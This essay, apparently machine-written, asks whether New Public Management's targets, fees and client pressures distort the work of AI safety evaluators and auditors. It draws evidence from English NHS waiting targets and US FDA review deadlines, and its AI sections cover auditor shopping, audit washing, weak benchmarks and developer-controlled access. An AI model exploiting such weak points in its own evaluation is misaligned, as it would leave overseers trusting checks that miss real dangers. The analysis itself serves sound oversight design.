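# New Public Management and AI safety bodies: what happens when evaluators and auditors are judged by commercial measures

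## What New Public Management is and what it predicts about evaluators

New Public Management (NPM) is the practice of running public services with private-sector methods, including explicit targets, contracts, competition between providers and attention to the customer. Governments in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and many other rich countries adopted it from the late 1970s onwards, in areas including schooling, health care and local government. The name comes from Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration. In "A Public Management for All Seasons?", Hood (1991) treated it as a loose label for a set of doctrines that reformers tended to adopt together. According to *Christopher Hood*, a British Academy memoir (Page and McLean, 2025), scholars still regard that article as a definitive statement of what the movement was about.

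Some of the bodies that came under these methods, such as inspectorates, regulators, test laboratories and auditors, exist to check other people's work. They produce judgements, which are harder to count than hip operations or miles of resurfaced road. Managers and funders can still measure how many judgements they produce, what each one costs and whether the customer is satisfied. The organisations that now test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities may face the same pressures, depending largely on how their own performance is measured.

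### Business ontology and market Stalinism

Some of the best-known hostile terms for these reforms come from Mark Fisher, an English cultural critic who spent much of the 2000s teaching in a further education college, where most students were between 16 and 19. *Capitalist Realism* (Fisher, 2009) argued that three decades of politics had installed a "business ontology", the assumption that everything in society, including hospitals and schools, should obviously operate as a business. An ontology is a theory of what exists, and on Fisher's account people had come to treat the business model as a fact about the world rather than a value that somebody might dispute. *Anti-Humanism and the Humanities in the Era of Capitalist Realism* (Fisher, 2013) later defined the term more narrowly, as the idea that business metrics are the measure of all culture.

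Fisher used the term "market Stalinism" for what he saw inside public services, where market pressure is combined with targets set by officials. The college where he taught was funded according to exam results, attendance and the number of students it kept, so it could not afford to expel anyone, and the students knew it. He drew the comparison with Stalinism from the White Sea Canal of 1931–33. Soviet engineers lacked the time and equipment to dig it deep enough for modern cargo, but visiting writers sailed along it and praised it. Fisher argued that both systems value the symbol of an achievement above the achievement itself. Much public work is hard to count, so managers compare written representations of it, and staff learn to work on the representations. For example, teachers drill pupils for exams, and hospitals perform many routine procedures in place of a few serious and urgent operations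 because the routine ones improve their figures more.

These claims are polemical. Fisher gives no data for the sentence about hospitals, and claims that targets become ends in themselves everywhere, with "iron predictability", which no one could establish from one college. An essay in New Left Review on Fisher's career praises the book's "polemical force" and its coinages, and observes that it uses popular culture as evidence; the book opens with a reading of the film *Children of Men*. Fisher may still be right, but a diagnosis this general is hard to disprove. Testing it requires a more detailed theory of who changes what they do, under which measure, and why.

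### Hood's doctrines

Hood supplies most of those parts. The article lists seven doctrines, each with the reason that reformers usually gave for it.

| Doctrine | What it meant in practice | Reformers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on professional management | Named people at the top, with freedom to manage | Accountability needs a clear holder of responsibility |
| Explicit standards and measures | Goals, targets and indicators, preferably in numbers | Accountability needs clear goals; efficiency needs a hard look at them |
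| Control by output | Money and rewards that follow measured performance | Results matter more than procedures |
| Smaller separate units | Corporate-style units with their own budgets, dealing at arm's length | Units of manageable size; a split between those who provide for a service and those who produce it |
| Competition | Fixed-term contracts and public tendering | Rivalry lowers costs and raises standards |
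| Private-sector management style | Flexible hiring and pay, more public relations | The tools have proved themselves in business |
| Discipline and thrift | Lower direct costs, resistance to union demands, lower "compliance costs" for business | The state should do more with less |

The reformers were responding to real complaints. On the conventional view, which Hood (2000) summarised with some scepticism, NPM was an attempt to correct traditional public organisations' failings in efficiency and in service to citizens. When a service was slow or poor, responsibility was spread so widely that no one in particular answered for it. The people who produced a service often had the most say in how it ran. A department that both commissioned and supplied the work had little reason to ask whether someone else could do it faster or for less. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand also embraced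 the reforms, so NPM was not a project of the political right alone.

New Public Management drew on the new institutional economics, which studies incentives closely and favours giving users a choice, and on business managerialism, the view that management is a portable skill and matters more than technical expertise. Hood doubted that the two fitted together, because "free to manage" and "free to choose" are different slogans. In an inspectorate, the first freedom lets managers set the inspectors a quota, while the second lets customers pick their inspector.

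Under thrift, the table includes the reformers' aim of limiting the costs that compliance imposes on business. These include the cost of undergoing an inspection, so a quick, undemanding inspection counts as a gain before anyone has checked what it missed.

Most critics in 1991 accused NPM of sacrificing equity to efficiency. Hood thought the accusation was weak, because defenders could reply that the framework was neutral and that anyone who cared about equity could write it into the targets. To answer this reply, a critic has to show that some aims need a different kind of organisation and can't be met by adjusting NPM. Hood attempted this by sorting administrative values into three families, each with its own kind of failure: waste where frugality comes first, bias or abuse of office where honesty and fairness come first, and catastrophe where resilience comes first.

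Each family calls for a different organisational design. An organisation built for frugality has fixed, checkable goals and little slack, and is controlled through measured output. One built for resilience needs spare capacity, several objectives, and staff who can admit a mistake without ruin. It also needs to be controlled through inputs and process, because control by measured output increases the pressure to misreport. Hood hypothesised that a single design can often serve two of the families but rarely all three.

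Evaluators of dangerous products exist for the sake of honesty and resilience. If NPM puts frugality at the centre, they should be among the bodies where those two values suffer. Hood left this question open. He notes that NPM assumes public servants are honest while removing some of the protections for that honesty, such as fixed salaries and permanent tenure. He also calls for research on whether cost-cutting and contracting out are compatible with a safety culture at the front line.

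### Auditing as ritual

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, wrote that there had been an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Medical, technology, environmental, quality and teaching audits had been added to the older audit of accounts. The book's subtitle is *Rituals of Verification*. A ritual, in this sense, is a procedure whose performance reassures people whether or not it reveals anything.

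A check can become a ritual because auditors can seldom watch the work itself, so they look at records and the organisation's internal controls. The organisation then reorganises itself to have records and controls worth examining. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, quotes Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". It also draws on Brian Pentland, another scholar of auditing, for the idea that audits turn something untrustworthy into a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with. Audits provide this comfort in much the same way whether or not the underlying work is sound.

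Fisher gives an example from the college. Ofsted, the English education inspectorate, had replaced a heavy inspection every four years or so with a light one for any college that could show its internal assessment worked, so inspectors were now examining the college's system for judging itself. A line manager told the lecturers that their log-books were not self-critical enough, then assured them that nobody would ever act on the criticisms. This is a single anecdote from a hostile source, but it is a clear example of decoupling, which means following a procedure without letting it affect the decisions it should govern.

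In a 1994 article for The Independent, Power argued that rigorous audits are necessary because business and the public sector both tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. But Power objected that a narrow conception of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability, especially local and face-to-face ones. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) answers critics of the thesis with a model in which the audit trail is a formative process, meaning that it shapes the organisation that produces it. This account does not depend on who pays for the audit. Even an audit that costs the organisation nothing can be a ritual, which is a reason to keep Power's explanation separate from financial ones.

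### Three measures, six predictions

A commercial measure is a standard borrowed from business and used to judge an evaluator's work. Three matter here: throughput, cost and client satisfaction. Throughput is the number of reviews, tests or audits completed in a given time, or the speed of each. A garage owner measures it by counting how many roadworthiness tests the mechanics finish in a day. Cost is the price of the evaluation, and a landlord goes by it when hiring whichever firm will certify the boilers for the lowest fee. Client satisfaction is the approval of whoever buys or receives the judgement, shown by ratings or repeat business. A driving examiner would be judged by it if their bonus depended on the ratings candidates gave after the test.

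None of the three measures whether the brakes work, and the other drivers, who have the most at stake in that, are not the testers' clients. All three are still reasonable things to want. Slow tests keep safe cars off the road, and a learner has every right to object to a rude examiner.

Six predictions about evaluators follow from Hood's doctrines, Power's account of audit and some ordinary economics of incentives.

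1. Evaluators move their effort to whatever the measure counts. Staff have limited hours, and a reward for finished reviews makes every hour spent on a puzzling result more expensive to the person who spends it; economists have a formal model of this division of effort. The outcome is output distortion, which means meeting a target at the expense of work that the target does not count.

2. Results bunch just inside limits and deadlines. If a review has to finish within thirty days, day 12 and day 29 earn the same credit and day 31 earns blame, so reviewers gain a great deal by not being late and nothing by being early. This threshold effect can come from honest extra effort, from a rushed decision or from a doctored date, and the bunching does not reveal which.

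3. Auditors go easy on clients who pay them. Under the auditee-pays model, in which the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor, a harsh report can send next year's fee to a rival firm. Nobody has to offer a bribe for this to work.

4. Cost cutting lowers quality where the buyer cannot see it. A contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, and the buyer sees the invoice and the delivery date but not the test that the contractor cut short. The standard economic model of contracting out turns on this gap.

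5. Procedures come apart from decisions. A certificate begins to satisfy regulators, customers and journalists as soon as it exists, while acting on the findings costs money and delay. An organisation under pressure therefore has a reason to obtain the certificate and decide as it would have decided anyway.

6. Contracting out drains expertise from the body that does it. People learn to test by testing, so a body that buys in its tests loses the staff who could run them and, some time later, the staff who could tell whether the contractor ran them well. Hood records a related charge by critics of NPM, that its budget and control changes damaged "elementary but essential competences at the front line".

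The reformers also made a prediction, that measured performance would really improve. They expected that if a named person was responsible for a published number and money depended on it, patients would wait less, reviewers would decide sooner and taxpayers would get more for what they spent. The reasoning is not naive, since a body that nobody measures can also neglect its work, even for decades, without any figures to reveal it. The reformers' prediction is compatible with several of the six predictions. A regulator might honestly cut its review times and still neglect its follow-up work, and the argument would then be about how much the follow-up was worth.

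For a long time there was little evidence on whether New Public Management worked. Hood could point to one serious study, from 1988, which found tentative signs that a stronger orientation to results went with higher productivity, but it had no control groups and did not fully test for background trends or for people's tendency to work better while being studied. Hood returned to the question with Ruth Dixon in *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015), a book about Britain that examined outsourcing, private finance and the Next Steps programme, which had put professional managers in charge of government work that ministers used to oversee closely. Page and McLean summarise the book as finding little evidence that the reforms had met the hopes behind them, and rather more for a negative verdict. These findings concern British government in general, so inspectors and auditors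 could have done better than the average, or a good deal worse.

The same memoir restates economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure stops being valid once it becomes a target. Reformers and critics both expect the reported figures to improve, reformers because the work has improved and critics because staff have learned to produce good figures. An evaluator's own statistics therefore cannot show which explanation is right, and someone has to assess the work using a different measure.

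### Who tests AI, and what would settle the matter

Abdu and Jacobs, in *The Standards Metaphor*, name academia, government and industry as the traditional testers of AI systems, now joined by non-governmental organisations and young political movements. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are evaluated mainly by government institutes, independent evaluators, their own safety teams and auditors whose work a law requires. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. Outsiders typically get access because a developer has opted in or has commissioned and paid for the work, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Newer forms include the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who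 works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence to certify developers against safety outcomes. The quality of all these evaluations is very hard to observe. A danger that the testers missed may never show because no user sets it off, or it may show years later in a form that nobody traces back to the test. A clean report looks the same whether it took two months or an afternoon. Boiler inspections are also hard to judge, but there are so many boilers that some eventually fail and reveal bad inspections. The tests available to AI evaluators are also doubtful. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 of the field's standard safety tests and documents failures and limitations common among them.

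People who design oversight for AI already write as if some of the six predictions held. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid payments that depend on the outcome. On decoupling, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for an audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system, and warns that a badly designed standard can encourage it. Most of these precautions are modelled on experience in other industries. They show what careful people fear, but are only weak evidence of what AI evaluators do.

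Getting better evidence starts with establishing, rather than assuming, what a body's managers, funders or clients measure and pay for, because a commercial measure can't distort the work of an evaluator who isn't judged by one. Where such a measure exists, the predictions gain support if behaviour changes soon after it is introduced, if similar bodies without it do not change, and if someone who independently repeats the work finds it worse than the reports suggested. The best evidence would be that the distortion shrinks when an evaluator moves to a different paymaster or target.

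It would count against the predictions if the figures improved and an independent check found the uncounted work no worse. Critics of NPM sometimes make it hard to see how any such result could count against them. In CaMP Anthropology's *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), Shore and Wright complain that when managerial reforms fail, the usual response is to blame the workers or a lack of competition and to demand more reform, which leaves NPM "impervious to its own failures". The complaint applies to the old defence that somebody merely chose the wrong targets, but it would apply equally to a critic who read every good figure as gaming. The predictions can also fail one at a time, since an auditor may resist a paying client and still produce reports that change no decision.

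In AI testing, other causes could produce many of the same symptoms as commercial measures. Frontier developers race to release models, which can shorten testing even if nobody has set the testers a target. If that is the cause, testing time should shrink further when a competitor's launch is near. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, which would make work shallow at a well-funded public institute as much as at a contractor on a fixed fee. Many evaluators also lack any legal power to demand access or delay a release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too far risk losing access or facing legal threats. Findings from people in that position could be ignored however good they were and whatever anyone paid for them. A commercial measure is to blame only if evaluators judged by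 it do worse than evaluators who are not, but who are just as short of time, staff and legal power.

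## Waiting-time targets in English health care

In the early 2000s the government put hospitals and ambulance services in England under strict waiting-time targets. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but did not adopt the regime. Comparing the countries is therefore a good test of what people do when their jobs depend on a throughput measure, in this case how quickly patients are seen. Hospitals treat patients rather than check other people's work, so they are only a partial guide to how evaluators would behave.

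### How the regime worked

The National Health Service (NHS) is tax-funded and largely free to patients. Someone who needs a non-urgent operation sees a family doctor, waits to see a specialist, and then waits again for a hospital bed. Long waits had been a problem for 40 years. In the 1990s an official charter promised English patients admission within 18 months, but no strong sanctions backed it up. According to *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, the London School of Economics' account of research by the management scientist Gwyn Bevan, the older system even rewarded failure by giving extra resources to hospitals that did badly.

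Tony Blair's Labour government replaced this system in stages. In 1998 the Treasury began to attach performance targets to departmental budgets, including ten or so for health. In 2001 a new Delivery Unit started tracking a shorter list for the prime minister. The Department of Health also began to give each NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, a yearly rating of between zero and three stars. Inspectorates later took over the ratings, which by the middle of the decade covered about 600 organisations. The fifth and last set came out in July 2005, as Bevan and Hood (2006) note in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*

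Each rating condensed about 50 targets and indicators into one score, centred on a small group of key targets. Seven of the ten key targets concerned waiting, according to *Performance Management Strategy* (Elkomy and Cookson, 2018). By the end of March 2001 no patient was to wait more than 18 months for a non-urgent admission, and the limit then fell in three-month steps to six months in December 2005. Emergency departments had to deal with a rising share of patients within four hours, which reached 98 per cent in December 2004. Ambulances had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, a target that dated from 1996 but became a key target for the star ratings only in 2002–03.

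The ratings were public, and managers whose trusts missed the key targets could lose their jobs. A more successful trust could take over a failing one. Managers of high-scoring trusts received more freedom from oversight and could keep some of their surpluses. Bevan and Christopher Hood named the regime "targets and terror". Bevan had been a director at the Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate that helped to develop the ratings.

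### A part for the whole

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, argued that governing by targets depends on two demanding assumptions. One, which they call synecdoche, is that a part can stand for the whole. A government cares more about some aspects of a hospital's work than others, and it can measure only a few of these priorities well. Bevan and Hood call the good measures "dials". Most indicators are "tin openers", meaning that a bad figure prompts an investigation but doesn't show whether care was poor. A high crude death rate, for example, may reflect poor care or sicker patients. Some priorities have no usable data at all. Targets are therefore safe only if the omitted work doesn't matter, or if the good measures cover enough of the whole.

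The other assumption is that gaming stays rare. Bevan and Hood define gaming as hitting the target while missing its point, or letting performance slip where no target applies. How much gaming occurs depends on the people involved, whom they divide into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. A London trust, for example, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work of its own accord. "Honest triers" do not volunteer bad news but do not manipulate the figures. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but game the system if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when suspicion grew.

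A target regime works only if saints and honest triers are and remain the majority. Bevan and Hood doubted that they would stay in the majority. An honest manager who reports a missed target may be sacked, while another who adjusts the figures keeps the job, so honest managers learn that honesty can put their jobs at risk. When a trust reports success, ministers cannot tell whether all is well, whether staff have neglected unmeasured work or met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether the figures are false.

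In *Gaming in targetworld*, Hood (2006) drew on documents and interviews with senior officials to suggest that Blair's targets had produced three kinds of gaming familiar from Soviet planning: threshold effects, output distortion and ratchet effects. A ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's result. Managers then hold back to avoid a harder target, like the Soviet factory directors who knew to beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25.

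Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A single national limit encourages bunching, but replacing it with limits based on each unit's past record gives every unit a reason to hold back. For non-urgent admissions, the government avoided part of this problem by announcing the falling limits years in advance, so no hospital could get an easier target by doing badly.

### What happened at eight minutes

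Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in English emergency departments; between April and June 2004, 5.3 per cent did. Before the star ratings, some ambulance services reached 40 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes; by the end of 2002–03, the worst reached nearly 70 per cent. In March 2003, English hospitals reported virtually nobody waiting more than 12 months for a non-urgent admission, compared with 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

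The Commission for Health Improvement then examined the ambulance times and found evidence in a third of trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Journeys vary with distance and traffic, so the number of responses should tail off unevenly from one minute to the next. A graph of the corrected times instead has a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that somebody had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine. Trusts also had some discretion over what they counted. The share of emergency calls they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started.

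Emergency departments used other methods to meet their targets. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up vehicles that other people needed. To meet a separate limit on how long admitted patients could wait for a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Hospitals also brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. In 2004–05 the official figures put 96 per cent of patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported leaving within that time. Faulty memory may explain some of the 19-point gap, but probably not all of it.

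The worst case Bevan and Hood describe is one of output distortion. A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, probably an undercount.

It is much harder to say how common such behaviour was. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Another public auditor spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood concluded from studies like these that a significant minority of organisations, between 7 and 33 per cent, gamed the targets. The range is wide because nobody audited the data systematically and much of the evidence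 came from occasional inquiries.

Bevan and Hood call this gap the "audit hole", and their explanation for it applies to evaluators as well as hospitals. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories were judged by the same figures as the factories, so they tolerated or encouraged gaming. English ministers also wanted good waiting times to announce. Bevan and Hood recommended regular data audits, some unpredictability in what inspectors would check, and more in-person visits. At the time they wrote, assessment was instead moving towards self-assessment and data that regulators could read without visiting.

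### England and Scotland compared

These examples show that gaming occurred and sometimes did serious harm, but not whether patients in general were better or worse off. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) examined that question by comparing England with Scotland. The UK government set health policy for both countries until 1999, when Scotland took control of its own health service and chose not to copy the English regime. Scotland's official maximum wait in 2000 was 12 months, stricter than England's 18, but the Scottish government neither published each hospital's waiting times nor tied managers' jobs to them.

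The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in England and subtracts the change in Scotland over the same years:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

If both countries would otherwise have followed the same path, the remainder is the effect of the targets. Propper and colleagues used quarterly data from 1997–98 to 2003–04, leaving out the year in which power changed hands. They estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

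Most of that difference comes from longer waits in Scotland. On the paper's coefficients, waits at the 90th percentile rose by 48 days in Scotland, after allowing for a trend common to both countries, and fell by only about seven in England. The large estimate is therefore right only if English waits would otherwise have grown as Scottish ones did. Propper and colleagues support this assumption by pointing to similar trends in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the regime. Their companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found that the share of people waiting more than six, nine and 12 months also fell relative to Scotland, in both published and unpublished data.

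They then looked for the expected damage and found little of it. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-urgent patients than the comparison with Scotland would predict, without cutting emergency admissions or sending patients home sooner. Relative to Scotland, the 30-day death rate fell by 0.33 percentage points among all admitted patients, from an average of 1.7 per cent, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart-attack patients, from an average of 15.8 per cent. Non-urgent waits did not bunch at the limit either. Hospitals would have gained little from bunching, because a patient just inside one year's limit would be well outside the next year's.

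Propper and colleagues found some manipulation. They measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of patients on its waiting list who would exceed the time limit within the quarter unless treated. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 per cent, but hospitals also suspended about 2 per cent more patients from the list and removed over 2.5 per cent more. Suspended patients did not count towards the target. Propper and colleagues thought this was probably better list management, or too small to affect overall outcomes. They also conceded that their quality measures were crude and covered only patients whom hospitals had treated. Such measures, which included death rates, could miss patients who were removed from the list and never had an operation, or who went blind after a cancelled eye appointment.

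Elkomy and Cookson found firmer signs of output distortion in a later period. Across 161 English trusts from 2010–11 to 2013–14, those with shorter average waits had more patients readmitted within 28 days of discharge. OHE, the health economics institute that Cookson was about to lead, noted that hospitals were close to full and suggested that some had freed beds by discharging people too early. But patients at trusts with shorter waits also reported greater improvements in their health, perhaps because other hospitals had become more efficient, for example by moving to day surgery.

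This evidence is weaker than the comparison with Scotland. By 2010 the star ratings had been gone for five years, although waiting targets remained, and the study had no group of hospitals without targets. A link between short waits and readmissions could therefore arise for reasons unrelated to the ratings or the targets. The evidence is still useful because a hospital's waiting figures would not include failures such as readmissions.

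### The four-hour target and deaths

Doctors and journalists attacked the four-hour emergency target more than most targets, often for making staff watch the clock instead of the patient. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) examined all 155 English hospital trusts and found large improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006. It found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

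Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined whether the target affected survival. They had no systematic data from before the target and no comparison group, because the target applied to every major emergency department in England. Instead, they used the spike in departures in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit, when more than one patient in ten left the department in 2011–13. Using data on 24.7 million visits, they fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times well away from the limit and estimated from it how many patients would have left at each point between three hours and six hours 40 minutes without the target.

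The spike raises death and admission rates just before four hours simply because patients who would have left later, and who tend to be sicker, now leave earlier. Gruber and colleagues worked out how much of the change this shift in timing could explain, and attributed the rest to the target's effect on care. Among patients whose visits fell in that window, waits were 21 minutes shorter on average. Their chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent, but the extra admissions brought no significant increase in treatment on the wards. Many of these patients seem to have been admitted to meet the target. Costs rose by about 5 per cent.

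Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent of the expected rate. After a year the reduction was about 3 per cent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) estimates that there were around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone, at a cost per year of life broadly in line with treatments the NHS routinely funds.

Shorter waits and extra admissions could each have saved those lives, so Gruber and colleagues looked for cases where one had changed more than the other. Waits fell more for people with the most serious diagnoses, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did, and their death rates fell most. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions but waits changed little, and the effect on deaths stayed about the same. Both results suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions,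 reduced deaths. The biggest gains were among patients with conditions that need fast treatment, such as sepsis and stroke, while patients with several types of cancer had no gain.

The method assumes that patients whom staff hurried through before four hours resembled those who stayed longer. The two groups were similar in age and equally likely to have come by ambulance, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. The estimate describes only what would happen if the government removed the incentive overnight and left the staff, computers and habits of 2011–13 in place. It does not measure what the whole regime achieved from its introduction, and it comes from years in which most hospitals were meeting the target. By December 2019 hospitals were dealing with only 79.8 per cent of patients within four hours.

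Gruber and colleagues also checked whether staff had recorded false times. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and fewer than 1 per cent of records looked wrong on that test. So the four-hour and eight-minute spikes look much alike on a graph but had different causes. Many ambulance trusts had altered their records, while emergency departments really had moved patients faster, in some cases by admitting people who did not need a bed.

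### Targets outside the hospital

English hospitals may not be typical of NPM, because they had unusually strong incentives and a measure that patients cared about. Hood and Dixon judged the British reforms as a whole more negatively. In *Performance management that works?*, Greener searched the research literature for performance systems with some claim to sustained success and found two, both English. The overwhelming majority of the research he reviewed was about problems with performance management.

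One exception was a rating system for local councils, introduced after 2001, that graded them on a five-point scale from poor to excellent. Average scores rose each year. Council leaders had helped design the system, and they feared a bad grade because voters often removed the politicians responsible. Critics said that councils in poor areas tended to score lower for reasons outside their control, and that some councils found ways to cut services while raising their scores.

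The other system paid family doctors for meeting clinical standards, measured by over 80 indicators. Most practices hit their targets, and there is evidence that outcomes improved in areas such as diabetes care. Greener found little sign of the gaming seen in hospitals and attributed much of the success to doctors' belief that the indicators reflected good medicine. But the initial targets may have been too easy, and doctors came to resent later additions. In both systems, the benefits seem to have come mostly in the early years.

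Greener chose these cases because researchers had claimed they were successes, so the cases cannot show how often targets work. They do suggest that it helps if the people held to a target accept that it measures something worthwhile. Most patients and many doctors would have said that shorter waits were worthwhile.

### Why a wait is easier to measure

The English case supports the prediction that results bunch just inside a limit well, at least where the limit is fixed. It partly supports the prediction that effort shifts towards whatever is measured. Some hospitals neglected unmeasured work, in one case with terrible results, but death rates show no general decline in care. The reformers were also right that publishing a number and making someone's job depend on it can produce real improvement. The case does not test whether auditors go easy on firms that pay them, because the hospitals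 were not auditing paying clients.

According to LSE's account of Bevan's research, sanctions work when a target accurately measures something important and is hard to manipulate. They can make performance worse when the target is only a proxy, as is often the case in policing. LSE lists ambulance response times among the good measures, which seems generous given what the inspectors found. However, the inspectors could detect false entries because an ambulance arrives at a particular minute and a false entry leaves a trace in the data.

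A hospital wait has other advantages as a measure. Patients know roughly how long they waited, so a survey can check the official figure. Waiting is also bad in itself and can be dangerous. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, an account of a study of emergency admissions, reports one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. Researchers can find such effects because official records show who died and when.

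Safety evaluations have none of these advantages, because no survey or register can show what the evaluators missed. The time an evaluation takes is easy to record, and reviewers at the US drug regulator work to deadlines measured that way. But unlike a shorter wait for treatment, which benefits the patient even if nothing else changes, a shorter evaluation benefits the public only if the evaluators still find what they would have found with more time.

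## Review deadlines at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) resembles an AI testing body much more closely than a hospital does. Its reviewers examine other organisations' products, and a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until they approve it. Since 1992 the agency has also worked under review deadlines in exchange for fees from the companies whose drugs it reviews. The results are unusually easy to study because public records show when the agency approved each drug and which ones later proved dangerous.

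### The bargain of 1992

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). Critics complained less about the drugs it rejected than about how long it took to approve others, and organised patients, including people with AIDS, objected to the delays as forcefully as the companies did. The agency had long disliked the idea of charging companies for reviews. According to Woodcock and Junod, in the FDA's own history of the fees, its planners set out their many concerns again in 1983 in response to the Grace Commission, the Reagan administration's private-sector survey of how to control government costs.

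Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992 as part of *Public Law 102-571*. The act charged companies fees on their applications, manufacturing sites and products already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) explains that the agency could spend the money only on drug review, and only in addition to what it already spent there. In return, the agency agreed to performance goals with the industry. The goals were to review nine in ten standard applications within 12 months, and the same share of "priority" applications, for drugs that promised a significant improvement on existing treatment, within six. In 1997 the goal for standard applications fell to 10 months.

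These goals count decisions rather than approvals, and a company owes its application fee whether or not its drug is approved. It also cannot take the drug to another regulator for the American market. The fees therefore do not create an auditee-pays model, in which a harsh auditor loses the client, but they do put pressure on the agency as a whole, because the Act expires every five years and Congress has to renew it. The current version runs to the end of fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*. If it lapsed, the agency would lose its authority to collect the fees. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, notes that in past cycles the approaching expiry date led to layoff notices for thousands of reviewers. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (KFF Health News, 2008) points out that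 no law obliges the agency to meet its deadlines. But if it missed them often, it would have to explain why to Congress, which decides whether to renew the fees that reviewers' jobs depend on.

### Approvals before the clock runs out

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has led the main research on the deadlines' effects. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the hazard of approval for each month of review, which is the chance that the agency approves a drug in that month if it has not already done so. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the hazard was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

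Standard drugs give a better test because their deadline moved. Under the 12-month limit, approvals peaked in month 12. After 1997, when the limit became 10 months, they surged in month 10 instead, although the drop afterwards was less clear. A change in the drugs themselves probably doesn't explain a two-month shift in the same year. The pattern also fits the agency's incentives. A drug that has missed its deadline can no longer count towards the annual goal, so reviewers have less reason to hurry with it.

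*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, published in The New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, compared the later safety problems of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at any other time. The deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. FDA staff found errors in the data, and in July 2008 the journal published their letter along with a correction from Carpenter's group, who stood by their conclusion.

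The 2012 paper repeated the comparison with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. This time the analysis adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the agency. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These drugs also drew more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular dosage forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

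The withdrawal figure is imprecise, although it is reported to two decimal places. The paper's standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 1.5 to about 32. Withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs determines the estimate.

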